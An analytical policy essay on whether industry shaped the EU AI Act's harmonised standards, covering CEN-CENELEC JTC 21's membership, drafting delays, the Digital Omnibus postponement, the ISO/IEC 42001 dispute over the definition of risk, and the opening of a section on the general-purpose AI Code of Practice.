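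This is a plausible reading of a judgment about finished standards, but it keeps most of the evidence that could show how industry influenced them out of public view. Two of the four tests for capture depend on signed amendments and successive drafts. Anyone can compare the enquiry draft with the published standard and see what changed, but not who asked for the change or why the committee agreed. Under CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct, participants who use information from outside the official minutes also may not reveal other members' identity or affiliation without their consent.

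The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and judged the Commission's review of standards meaningful, but suggested ways to make the standards bodies more open. The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026.

### What the Commission found in the drafts

In February 2025 the Commission reviewed all the draft standards for the AI Act. About a dozen officials from its digital department and the Joint Research Centre compared them with the checklist. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission's account does not name individual drafts.

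A text meant to make a duty testable is seriously flawed if it has too little detail. On accuracy, though, the Commission's request makes detail harder to achieve, because the experts must write firm rules about the choice of metrics, which the Commission has left to providers.

The review does not show who caused the faults. Firms have a motive to prefer vague requirements because they are cheap to meet. But a committee with members from more than 20 countries may settle on vague wording because nobody objects to it. These experts also had no earlier standard of this kind to copy.

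The Commission's comments affected the drafting. When it later reviewed the cybersecurity draft, it listed improvements the text needed before it could support a presumption of conformity. ETUC reported that by December 2025 the drafting team was comprehensively rewriting the document. The Commission also promised to assess every requested standard before its public enquiry. These assessments should catch such faults earlier, and they give officials more influence over the wording than their lack of a vote suggests.

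### Missed deadlines and a shorter route

The 2023 request set a deadline of April 2025. In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC warned of significant delays, and they missed the deadline. The replacement request gave them until 31 August 2025, ten weeks after the Commission adopted it, and they missed that deadline too.

Slides for national delegates in *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025) attribute the delay to the novelty and complexity of the subject, the time needed to reach consensus, and the many experts who had never drafted a standard. Commission officials told JTC 21 in November 2025 that the main cause was a shortage of technical expertise.

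None of this is evidence that firms stalled on purpose. In December 2025, however, the group on risk management was still working through more than 400 requests to reconsider points in its draft. Under Wagner's theory of information capture, such a load would favour members whose employers pay for their time, even if nobody intended it. To test this here, a researcher would need to know who filed the requests and how many improved the text.

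CEN and CENELEC had already tried shorter administrative steps and extra staff support. In October 2025 their technical boards also asked JTC 21 to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*). The working groups would then receive each draft for information and final comments before the public enquiry. If the enquiry was positive, the standard could skip the formal vote, and the committee would deal with the comments in the next version. The boards called the measures exceptional and temporary, and aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

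EN 18286 did go to a formal vote, so its dates allow a rough estimate of how much time skipping the vote could save. The vote ended 20 weeks after the European enquiry closed, and the citation followed 18 weeks later. At the same pace, another draft whose enquiry closes on 31 December 2026 would be cited in late September 2027 if it went to a vote, ten weeks before the duties for Annex III systems begin. Skipping the vote could save up to 20 weeks, which would move the citation to early May and give providers almost seven months to adapt. The saving would probably be smaller, since someone still has to prepare the text for publication.

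People outside the committee lose the most from the shorter route. Suppose a hospital statistician uses the enquiry to point out that a proposed test would pass one poor product in ten. On the ordinary route, the committee can correct the test before national bodies vote on the final text. On the shorter route, it can't make the correction until the next version. Until then, providers can rely on the flawed version unless the Commission refuses to cite it. National bodies also lose their second vote, which they could have used to reject a text that ignored serious comments.

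JTC 21 members outside the small group now comment on the six drafts instead of writing them. This gives the small group an advantage like that of the company in Wagner's study that gave the EPA a ready-made draft. But about 200 people registered for JTC 21's November 2025 meeting, and a group that large cannot easily write clear prose. If expertise really is scarce, it makes sense to put the most active experts to work on the worst delays.

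The small drafting group is therefore easier to defend than the decision to hold back comments. The boards could have kept the group and still required answers to any comment that identified a safety problem, though this would have added some weeks. Their decision has also produced little so far. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated by the Parliament's research service on 21 October 2026, lists every requested standard except EN 18286 as still in development. The drafts might have been even later without the small group, but none of the six was finished three weeks into the target quarter.

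### How the delay moved the law

When the boards met in October 2025, the first high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026. Even on the faster plan, most standards would not have been ready until after the duties they were meant to explain had taken effect.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the high-risk duties begin only once standards and other aids were available, subject to a final cut-off date. Under this proposal, slow drafting by the committee could have delayed the duties until as late as the cut-off, including for firms that employ drafters.

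Legislators chose fixed dates instead. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It delayed the duties for Annex III systems by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It delayed those for Annex I systems, which would probably include the melanoma detector, by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. JTC 21 can no longer delay the duties simply by working slowly, although legislators could postpone them again.

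Industry had asked for a longer delay than the Omnibus granted. In June 2025 CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Apple, Google and Meta, urged EU leaders to pause the Act's implementation. A week later, dozens of European companies published an open letter calling for a two-year halt. The Omnibus gave high-risk providers 12 to 16 more months and kept 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date.

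Firms campaigned for a delay, but there is a good alternative explanation for why they got it. The Omnibus attributes the heavier than expected burden on firms to the late arrival of both the standards and the national arrangements for supervision and conformity assessment. It is easy to confirm that the standards were late, because providers had no cited standard on the original starting date. A claim of capture would need evidence that firms deliberately slowed the drafting, or that officials would have kept the original dates if nobody had campaigned.

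Some critics think the changes gave industry too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". The postponement did leave the accuracy duty in place, but it also means that patients, job applicants and others whom these systems assess must wait longer for the protection these duties provide.

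### The standards in December 2026

EN 18286 is the only finished AI Act standard that the Official Journal has cited. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026 and announced its publication on 30 July. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for organisations in any sector that provide AI systems. It is a management-system standard, so a provider can use it to show that it has procedures for testing, keeping records and correcting faults, but it does not specify, for example, how often a melanoma detector may miss a cancer.

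The accuracy standard is the furthest behind schedule. In December 2025, JTC 21 expected to send a joint draft on accuracy and robustness to public enquiry on 11 February 2026. Six months after that date, it started work on a separate accuracy document. EN 18286 took almost nine months from the end of its enquiry to citation. At that pace, the new document's enquiry would need to end by about mid-March 2027 for the standard to be cited before the Annex III duties begin. Skipping the vote could extend that deadline to late July.

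The Omnibus requires the Commission to request further standards for firms that must comply with both the AI Act and the product laws in Annex I. Those standards should build on the cited AI Act standards, most of which do not exist yet.

The procedure may also change, because in October 2026 the Commission proposed a law to replace Regulation 1025/2012. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the law is meant to speed up standard-setting and give smaller companies more representation.

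## Representation: who writes the European AI standards

Under this procedure, the experts in JTC 21 settle most of a standard's wording before any national body votes on it. CEN and CENELEC do not publish these experts' names or employers. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that its officials can open the committee's membership list, but that the list shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. Any count of the experts who work for industry therefore has to use another method, and the results so far appear to conflict.

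### Two counts and two majorities

In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* estimated that 55% of JTC 21 members came from companies and consultancies. The group searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21, then added people whom other users' posts described as involved and a few more from sources such as conference profiles. Of the 143 people it found, 54 represented companies, 24 consultancies, 23 academia and think tanks, and 13 civil society. The published breakdown does not classify the other 29. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones, including four each at Microsoft and IBM.

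The group acknowledged that its list was incomplete and that it could not confirm everyone's membership. It saw no reason to think that some kinds of member were more likely than others to mention JTC 21 online, but there may be one. A committee member in Gornet's French doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025), lists publicity on LinkedIn among the rewards of the work, along with selling products and meeting people. A consultant looking for clients has more use for such publicity than a civil servant, so the method may overstate the commercial share.

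The European Commission acknowledged in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), dated 8 January, that industry "still represents the majority of participants" and called this a functional feature of highly technical standards. It added that the full list had more than 200 experts and that no official figures existed yet.

JTC 21 then ran its own questionnaire. Its task group on inclusiveness, which a trade union representative chairs, conducted the survey from 14 to 31 March 2025, according to ETUC (2025). It asked experts for their country, gender, past experience and the interest they represented. In its later reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission cited the results as evidence that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts.

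The reply gives neither a response rate nor a figure for each category. JTC 21 circulated the results internally in August 2025, and ETUC promised a public synthesis in its next newsletter, but the November 2025 issue did not contain one.

### How both could be right

The category of "independents" may explain the conflict. A consultant, especially one who works alone, could reasonably choose that label. If the questionnaire counted people like Corporate Europe Observatory's 24 consultants as independents, company staff would make up only 54 of the 143, or 38%. Which side holds the majority would then depend on whether consultants are counted with companies or with everyone else.

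Academia and civil society together account for 36 of the 143 people. Adding all 29 unclassified people brings the total to 65, seven short of the 72 needed for a majority. Within this sample, the Commission's statement can be true only if at least seven consultants count as independents. If all 24 do, at least 12 of the unclassified people must also be officials or belong to another of the Commission's categories. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because the Commission did not explain in its reply how the questionnaire treated consultants.

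A low or uneven response could produce the same result without any difference in labels. Suppose JTC 21 has 200 experts, of whom 110 work in industry. If 40% of the industry experts and 60% of the others respond, the survey gets 44 replies from industry and 54 from outside it. People outside industry would then make up 55% of respondents but only 45% of the committee. A survey about inclusiveness might well attract more answers from people who think the committee lacks it.

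Self-description is another source of error. Gornet found that many members have several affiliations, such as a university post and a company role, and they can choose which interest to report on a questionnaire. The two counts also covered different people at slightly different times, although the membership is unlikely to have changed much in two months.

A third count avoids some of these problems. Gornet obtained the register of Working Group 4, which is responsible for the accuracy standard, and looked up the main affiliation of each of the 218 people on it. Three in four came from the private sector. But Gornet classed only academics and government bodies as public, so "private" includes consumer groups, trade unions and standards bodies as well as firms. Multinational companies accounted for almost a third of the register.

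| Count | People covered | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate Europe Observatory | 143 people found online | 55% from companies and consultancies | Misses members who do not mention their role online |
| JTC 21 questionnaire, cited by the European Commission | Experts who replied | More than half from civil society, public authorities, academia or "independents" | No published response rate or treatment of consultants |
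| Gornet | 218 people registered with one working group | Three in four private; almost a third from multinationals | "Private" includes non-profit groups |

The counts are easier to reconcile for companies alone. Corporate Europe Observatory's figure is 38%, and Gornet's is almost a third, excluding smaller firms. Company staff are therefore probably a large minority of JTC 21. Whether commercial interests have a majority depends mostly on how one classifies the consultants.

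### Votes belong to countries

National standards bodies hold the votes, so even a perfect count of the experts would be a poor guide to voting. In Gornet's register, 49 of the 218 experts came through the French body, 25 through the German one and 20 through the British one, but a country gets no extra votes for having more experts. CEN and CENELEC weight each country's vote by the country's importance, under rules so complicated that they use a special tool to calculate the result.

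Each national body forms its position in a "mirror committee", which follows the work of the European one. Corporate Europe Observatory also examined three of these committees, and Kroet's *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* gives the industry share it found as 56% in France, 50% in the United Kingdom and 58% in the Netherlands. Civil society made up 4% of the French committee and two of the 89 members of the British one. These figures are more reliable than the LinkedIn count because they come from membership lists that the national bodies publish. They also describe the committees that decide how a country votes, but they cover only three countries.

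A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has an office. Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed more than ten people active in the field. One anonymous expert described seeing people from seven countries raise their hands and make much the same point. It looked like consensus until the expert realised that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, also recalled experts from different countries defending comments by colleagues at the same company.

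If a company has one employee on each of seven national committees and a charity has seven people on one committee, both have seven representatives. But the company can argue its case in seven committees before the countries meet. Its expertise does not obviously justify hearing the same point seven times, unless the seven employees have different specialisms.

Each country also has a head of delegation who speaks for it at JTC 21's plenary meetings, and Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Microsoft staff regularly head at least three delegations. The rules require heads of delegation to present the position agreed at home, but discussion often moves beyond what the national committee foresaw, and they then have to improvise. One expert described subtler methods of influence, which minutes would not record: "You can abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object."

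Most wording never comes to a vote because working groups decide by consensus. Gornet's interviewees found consensus hard to define. One described it as the lack of sustained opposition, and another put the usual majority at about two-thirds. Under either description, a few determined people with good reasons can delay a text. This gives a consumer group power out of proportion to its numbers, if it can send someone to every meeting where the text comes up.

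### Chairs, editors and the people who write

The roles of convenor and editor matter more than an ordinary seat. A convenor runs a working group's discussions and tries to bring members to agreement. An editor collects comments on one draft and directs changes to it.

The convenor of Working Group 2 comes from Small Business Standards, an EU-funded association that represents small and medium-sized firms. The working group is responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and wrote EN 18286. According to ETUC, the working group's members agreed unanimously on the draft they sent to public enquiry. This fits poorly with a simple picture of large technology companies controlling the committee, although a convenor has less say over the wording than an editor.

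Small firms also have their own reasons to shape a standard. One of Gornet's interviewees, who runs a small company, openly called the work "self-serving". If a standard defined a technical concept the way the company's product already used it, customers in any country that adopted the standard would find that the product already fitted it. The interview is unusually direct evidence of intent, but it does not show that the definition was worse for the public than the alternatives.

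Members need time to influence the text, whoever runs the group. According to ETUC, an early draft of the risk-management standard drew more than 1,300 comments, and an early draft of the quality-management standard drew more than 1,100. Discussing all 2,400 for five minutes each would take 200 hours, or five full working weeks, not counting time for redrafting.

Few members can spend that long. One of Gornet's interviewees estimated that about fifteen people were really active across all the working groups. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there followed the work and at most five wrote standards. These are two people's impressions of different committees, but both suggest that most registered members only watch. Gornet explains that many are there to read documents early and report to their employers. The small drafting group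 of October 2025 relied on the same minority.

If about fifteen people do most of the work, their affiliations matter much more than those of the other 200 or so members. Eight company employees would be a majority of the fifteen but only about 4% of the membership. JTC 21 would then resemble the imagined committee that depended on its three industry drafters, though nobody outside the committee can tell how closely without knowing who the active members are.

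Firms also have an advantage at the start of a draft. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy, for example on testing for bias, can submit it. The closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change. Such a policy may be useful as well as serving the company's interests, like the draft regulation that one company gave the EPA.

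According to another of Gornet's interviewees, industry at first opposed the "AI trustworthiness framework", the project that included the accuracy standard, but the Commission helped the project go ahead. Civil society experts also organise, forming alliances with academics and small firms. One interviewee admitted that "we collude sometimes" over strategy. Another reported bringing about fifteen people into CEN and CENELEC's work, and several said they tried to recruit people who shared their interests. Coordination alone is poor evidence of capture because every side does it, although large companies can do it in more countries at once.

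### Whom consultants speak for

Consultants are the hardest members to classify, because at JTC 21 meetings they give a name and a country but do not have to declare publicly who is paying them. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each have several people on the committee, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Its sources suggested that large companies also pay consultants to take part in national bodies in countries where they have no office. If so, some of the 24 consultants should be counted with company staff, but the sources did not identify any consultant or client.

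Gornet also heard of experts who help to write a standard and then sell advice on how to comply with it. The small-company head quoted above described telling large groups, in effect, that the people writing the standards could now help them to follow the rules.

These two sources of income create different incentives. A consultant paid by an AI provider has a reason to argue for requirements that are cheap to meet, while one who sells compliance advice may benefit from requirements that firms struggle to understand without help. Classifying all consultants as industry representatives hides the interest in selling advice, and classifying them as independent hides both interests. A public list of clients would show which consultants work for AI providers, but it might not show which ones sell compliance advice, because their clients may hire them only after the standard is finished.

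### What taking part costs

Gornet and the sociologist Hélène Herman interviewed 16 JTC 21 experts between April and October 2024. They chose people to cover the main kinds of member, including academics, consumer representatives, small firms, large technology companies and public authorities. They also attended Working Group 4's meetings. Interviewees with very different employers named many of the same obstacles, though a sample of 16 cannot show how common these experiences are across the committee.

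National standards bodies usually charge their members an annual fee. According to Gornet, academics and small firms are exempt, although some eligible experts had trouble joining without paying. Experts also typically cover their own travel and hotels. Large companies can spread the work over a team, while academics and civil society experts told Gornet that they struggled to find both time and money.

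Small firms face a similar problem. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel interviewed 23 European firms and found that the smaller ones were at a disadvantage. Small Business Standards can speak for such firms in general, but it lacks each firm's knowledge of its own product.

The procedures take a long time to learn. New members must learn many acronyms and document numbers, and find their way around a platform that holds hundreds of poorly sorted files. An expert from a non-profit organisation told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to documents. Drafts must also follow detailed rules of style. One of Gornet's interviewees recalled receiving hundreds of corrections to grammar and format from a veteran at ISO. Another estimated that the committee took two years to write two paragraphs proposing the trustworthiness standard. A charity's grant may run out before such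 slow work is finished, while company employees continue to receive a salary.

EU law gives four interests a place in the process through organisations that receive public grants. Small Business Standards represents small firms, ANEC represents consumers, ECOS represents environmental groups and ETUC represents workers. All four follow JTC 21, but their involvement varies widely. The European Commission describes ANEC as having experts in every working group, while ECOS seems mainly to monitor the work. Other groups, such as the children's rights organisation 5Rights, also participate actively. The Commission considers civil society much better represented in JTC 21 than in work on other product-safety laws.

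None of the four organisations has a vote, so they also need allies in the national committees. In early 2025 ANEC set up a task force of nine consumer representatives from eight countries, partly to prepare them for those committees, according to ETUC. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that gathering everyone's feedback while attending the meetings was already "a full-time job".

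Long-standing industry experts defended the procedures to Gornet, saying they had been refined over many years, and blamed some of the friction on newcomers who did not respect the rules. Gornet writes that the complexity sometimes seems designed to keep people out, but the interviews show only its effects, not why anyone introduced it. If a hospital statistician gives up after two baffling meetings, the committee may lose its only member who knows how often a melanoma detector fails in an ordinary clinic.

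## The starting text: international standards and the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

A committee's starting text is its default, and clauses that nobody has time to contest usually stay unchanged. Definitions are especially likely to survive. If a draft requires providers to "reduce risks" in thirty places, its definition of risk affects all thirty duties, but a member who reads only the duties may miss this. A public agency can supply the starting text, as NIST does with its zero drafts. For European AI standards, the obvious source is SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, which first met in 2018, three years before JTC 21 was set up.

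### How an ISO/IEC text becomes a European one

The Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO and the Frankfurt Agreement between CENELEC and IEC let the bodies share work instead of duplicating it. *European AI standardization and the AI Act* (Hilding and Fischer, 2024), a presentation from the Danish standards body, describes the Vienna Agreement as putting international work first. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the agreements give international work priority only where international standards meet European legislative and market requirements.

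A European committee can adopt a finished ISO/IEC text unchanged, adapt it, or write its own. For example, CEN and CENELEC adopted a 2021 ISO/IEC report on bias in AI systems as *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023*. The European and international bodies can also run a project in parallel, with one leading the drafting and the members of both voting. ETUC lists standards on logging and on evaluating language software among the parallel projects that ISO/IEC leads. JTC 21's experts can influence these texts, but SC 42 manages the drafting.

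Corporate Europe Observatory cites a 2023 CEN-CENELEC report in which 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's were direct adoptions of ISO or IEC texts. Those figures cover every kind of product. For AI, the group found that CEN-CENELEC had rated more than a third of JTC 21's draft standards as highly or very highly similar to ISO/IEC standards in a progress list. The list named editors for seven ISO/IEC standards, and six of the seven represented companies.

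### Who leads the ISO/IEC committee

SC 42 belongs to JTC 1, the joint committee of ISO and IEC on information technology. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) counts 75 national bodies, 49 of them full participants, and more than 800 experts. The American standards body, ANSI, provides the secretariat.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) states that a vice-president of Futurewei, the research arm of the Chinese company Huawei, chairs SC 42. ISO lists Wael Diab as chair until the end of 2027 but gives no employer, and the business plan gives only his country, the United States. Neither official source confirms or contradicts the claim about Huawei.

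The group also reports that many of SC 42's working groups have convenors from companies, including Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA. The business plan does not name the convenors. At least one was not a company employee in 2024, since Hilding, a consultant at the Danish standards body, signed the presentation as an SC 42 convenor. NSAI, the Irish standards body, says Ireland holds the convenorship of the trustworthiness group, but a country can give such a post to a company's employee. None of this refutes the claim about "many" groups, but checking it properly would require a public list of convenors and their employers.

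### What ISO/IEC 42001 covers

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, a few months before EU legislators adopted the AI Act. Like EN 18286, it is a management-system standard. Such standards require organisations to establish roles, risk processes and a cycle of continuous improvement, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

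Suppose a firm sells software that screens CVs for employers. CEN-CENELEC names hiring as a key example of high-risk AI. The software marks down gaps in employment, so it often rejects people whose disability has kept them out of work. An auditor checking the firm's management system would look for a procedure to find such faults, a person responsible for it, and records of its use. A product requirement would apply to the software itself, and might require it to reject qualified disabled applicants at most 1.2 times as often as other qualified applicants on a fixed set of test CVs. The firm could pass the audit even if its software failed this test.

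Sebastian Hallensleben, as chair of JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that ISO/IEC 42001 fits the AI Act poorly because it deals with organisations while the Act deals with products. This is true of most of the Act's high-risk requirements, but Article 17 requires providers to have a quality-management system, so a management-system standard is the right kind of document for it.

The European Commission had other reasons for ruling 42001 unsuitable for Article 17. It found "foundational differences" between the standard and the Act in their concepts of risk and the purposes of their management systems. The Commission made this assessment separately from its review of JTC 21's own drafts in February 2025.

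### Two notions of risk

ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The objectives are the organisation's own, and the effect can be good or bad. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. It is concerned with harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

Suppose 1,000 qualified people a year apply through the CV software, 100 of them disabled. The software wrongly rejects 90 of the 900 others, or 10%, and 40 of the 100 disabled applicants. At the same 10% rate, it would have rejected only 10 disabled applicants, so the fault causes 30 wrongful rejections a year. The firm puts the yearly chance of losing a discrimination case at 2% and the cost of losing at €500,000. Repairing the software would cost €60,000.

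| | Risk to the firm's objectives | Risk of harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| What the firm estimates | Chance and cost of losing a case | Number of people harmed and how seriously |
| Result | €10,000 a year | 30 people a year lose a chance of a job |
| If the chance of losing a case falls to 0.5% | €2,500 a year | Still 30 people |
| Case for the €60,000 repair | Weak, if only money counts | Strong, unless a cheaper measure prevents the harm |

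The third row shows the difference best. Rejected applicants seldom learn why an employer turned them down. The less they know, the safer the firm is, but this doesn't reduce the harm to them.

The example shows what the ISO definition permits, though many firms would do better. A firm using 42001 can make fairness one of its objectives. The standard also requires it to assess how its AI systems affect individuals and society, and to consider the results when it assesses risk. A careful firm would probably find the 30 people. But it would decide for itself how much they count against the cost of the repair, whereas Article 9 of the Act requires providers to reduce such risks by design as far as is technically feasible.

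An anonymous expert who sat on both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that ISO's definition of risk would have let companies "balance off profit against human rights". The expert said nobody on SC 42 had challenged the definition until JTC 21 had to apply it to a law. But Guide 51, which ISO and IEC wrote for safety standards, defines risk in nearly the same way as the Act, so Europe's departure from 42001 was partly a choice between two traditions within ISO.

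### The European text

The anonymous expert described "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use ISO/IEC 42001 as the European quality-management standard. A Microsoft employee who had edited 42001 at SC 42 also edited the matching project at JTC 21. The members eventually agreed to go through the text line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and replacing the rest. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the dispute delayed the start of work by more than a year.

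The result was CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft that later became EN 18286. It defines 55 terms, 32 of them with an ISO or IEC document as the source. Most of these 32 are uncontroversial, such as "audit" and "training". Of the eight terms on risk management, only "hazard" and "risk control" come from ISO or IEC, both from guides on safety. The definitions of "risk", "harm" and "severity" come from JTC 21's own draft on risk management. The experts thus kept most of the international vocabulary and replaced the part that conflicted with the Act.

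Notes in the draft also mark several clauses as modified from 42001, including those on the duties of top management. The draft's requirements for documenting failures to comply and how they were corrected are identical to those in 42001.

Some of the changes would matter to the CV-screening firm. In ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, quality includes meeting customers' expectations. The firm's customer is the employer, who may be happy with software that quickly cuts 1,000 applications to 50. The draft instead defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, including those that protect fundamental rights. Its definition of severity covers how many people a harm affects, whether anyone can put it right, and whether it falls on people at disproportionate risk. The draft also separates risks to how the management system works from risks to people, and warns against confusing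 them.

Other parts of the draft are weaker. An annex advises firms to consult the people their systems may affect, starting before design begins. A disability organisation could then have warned the firm about employment gaps before it wrote any code. But the annex is informative, so a firm can ignore it and still comply with the standard. The draft also leaves the details of risk management to a separate JTC 21 standard, which was still in development in October 2026.

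EN 18286 has given providers a presumption of conformity since October 2026. In the draft, the presumption covered nearly all of the quality-system requirements listed in Article 17, but it covered the risk-management requirement only if the provider also had a risk-management system that complied with Article 9.

### For and against starting from international standards

The best legal argument for using international texts comes from trade law. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, members must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to meet a legitimate objective. That exception probably allows members to depart from a definition of risk that leaves out the harm a law exists to prevent. Rewriting harmless clauses on record-keeping would be harder to justify,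 and JTC 21 did not rewrite them.

Firms that sell in many countries also want a single compliance system. Without one, the CV-screening firm might need a 42001 certificate for customers in Singapore and a separate system for the EU, with two sets of records about the same software. The problem is less severe than it could have been after the replacement of 42001, because prEN 18286 maps its clauses to ISO 9001 and 42001. The law firm CMS notes that this lets most organisations "adapt rather than rebuild".

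SC 42's business plan describes the committee as a source of general standards that other committees can build on. SC 42 has more than 85 liaisons with other bodies, and it collected over 185 examples of AI in use to work out what standards are needed. JTC 21 is short of experts and would find this hard to reproduce. The plan also states the aim of speeding up AI adoption, which it pairs with "responsible adoption". The aim of faster adoption is compatible with protecting job applicants, but it differs from the aim of Article 17.

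Civil society groups object mainly to who can take part. Dornier, the former BEUC representative, told Corporate Europe Observatory that the EU-funded groups have no automatic right to join ISO/IEC work and would need to double their resources to take part. The European Commission acknowledges that these groups still struggle to contribute to international standards. None of the contributors to ETUC's newsletter could attend SC 42's October 2025 meeting in Sydney in person, so the newsletter's coverage was based on the meeting documents. By contrast, the consumer group ANEC contributed to the European standard EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

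Evidence on the balance of interests within ISO is poor. Corporate Europe Observatory's most recent figures come from a 2004 study of ISO standards, in which industry and consultants made up half the participants and non-governmental organisations 3%. The Observatory's sources described SC 42 as almost entirely Big Tech. That seems inconsistent with a committee of 75 national bodies, but it may be true of the smaller number of people who write the texts.

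Critics also complain that ISO/IEC standards often contain recommendations where the AI Act needs requirements. The anonymous expert blamed lobbying by technology firms, because "requirements cost industry a lot of money". The complaint may be true of other documents, but 42001 does contain requirements, and firms can get certified for meeting them.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that industry's role in standard-setting and the discretion the Act leaves to providers could weaken the limits on AI systems that act on their own. The history of ISO/IEC 42001 supports this prediction only in part, since the Commission's objection led to a text closer to the law.

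### Whether this was capture

The first of the four tests for capture is whether industry's interest differed from the rule's purpose. It did here, at least on the definition of risk. Firms that already used 42001 would have saved the cost of adapting their systems, and the CV-screening firm could have defended leaving its software unrepaired. Nobody has published an estimate of these savings, so the strength of the motive is unknown.

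The evidence that industry influenced the text is mixed. The Microsoft employee's two editing roles show that the company had access to both texts, but editors also make changes that other people want. The only source for the reported push for 42001 is one anonymous expert. To determine industry's influence, a researcher would need to see the proposals and who made them, but JTC 21's confidentiality rules keep that information private.

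The third test is not met, because the European text moved closer to the law's purpose. JTC 21 replaced the definition of risk that served firms best, and its working group agreed unanimously on the replacement.

The fourth also fails, because the events have good innocent explanations. ISO expects all its management-system standards to share core definitions, including the definition of risk, so SC 42 did not need to invent one that suited AI companies. Firms that had already invested in 42001 had an ordinary reason to want it recognised, and they could make a respectable argument for this from trade rules.

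Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies had prolonged the dispute to keep the work at ISO. Delay would have suited a firm that preferred the international text, but there is no direct evidence of intent. The outcome is also some evidence against the theory, since EN 18286 was the first AI Act standard to be finished. Smith notes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that this "home-grown" draft overtook the ISO-led standard on logging and reached public enquiry first.

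The dispute is therefore, at most, a failed attempt at capture. It probably failed because the Act defines risk, so officials could compare ISO's definition with the Act's. They have no such definition for accuracy. The draft of EN 18286 describes the ISO-led standard on evaluating language software as "critical for demonstrating accuracy". If that standard favoured a lenient way of measuring errors, nothing in the Act would plainly contradict it.

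### The gap on AI agents

Neither SC 42 nor JTC 21 has a ready text for AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little human supervision. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act's performance measures (accuracy, consistency and robustness) suit agents poorly. They also argue that the Act assumes a system has clear boundaries when it enters use and fairly stable risk afterwards.

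Their main illustration is an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The model found suppliers and stocked drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to people who asked. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. An accuracy score for single answers would not have predicted these losses, because they came from a long series of decisions and from customers who learned to exploit the system.

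The same problem would arise if the CV-screening firm replaced its software with an agent that searched for candidates, wrote to them and arranged interviews. A test on a fixed set of CVs would not show that the agent had failed to contact a disabled candidate, or that one had dropped out because the agent offered interviews only in an inaccessible building.

SC 42 has begun to plan for agents. In late 2025 ETUC reported an upcoming project to add agent-related terms to two of the committee's basic documents, including the one on AI concepts and terminology. The draft of EN 18286 takes its definitions of "inference", "prediction" and "training" from that document, so European standards could adopt the new terms too. The committee's 2025 business plan allows 36 months to look for possible projects on agents. That period would end around September 2028, after both sets of high-risk duties have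 begun to apply.

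## The EU code for general-purpose models: independent drafters and company access

The EU used a different method for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and underlie products such as ChatGPT. Thirteen outside experts wrote a Code of Practice for the companies that provide these models, and the companies, campaign groups, academics and governments commented on successive drafts. No company drafted the code, whereas a Microsoft employee could edit a standard in JTC 21. The code's history therefore gives some evidence on whether independent drafters are enough to stop a text from favouring industry.

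### How the experts drafted the code

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them and to adopt a copyright policy. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk", must also evaluate their models and reduce risks that could affect the EU as a whole. These duties are as general as the accuracy duty. Until harmonised standards exist, the code describes ways to meet them.

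The AI Office, a unit of the Commission, appointed the thirteen experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance for the most advanced models only. As Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2024) explain in *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office chose the experts partly for their independence, including their lack of financial interests.

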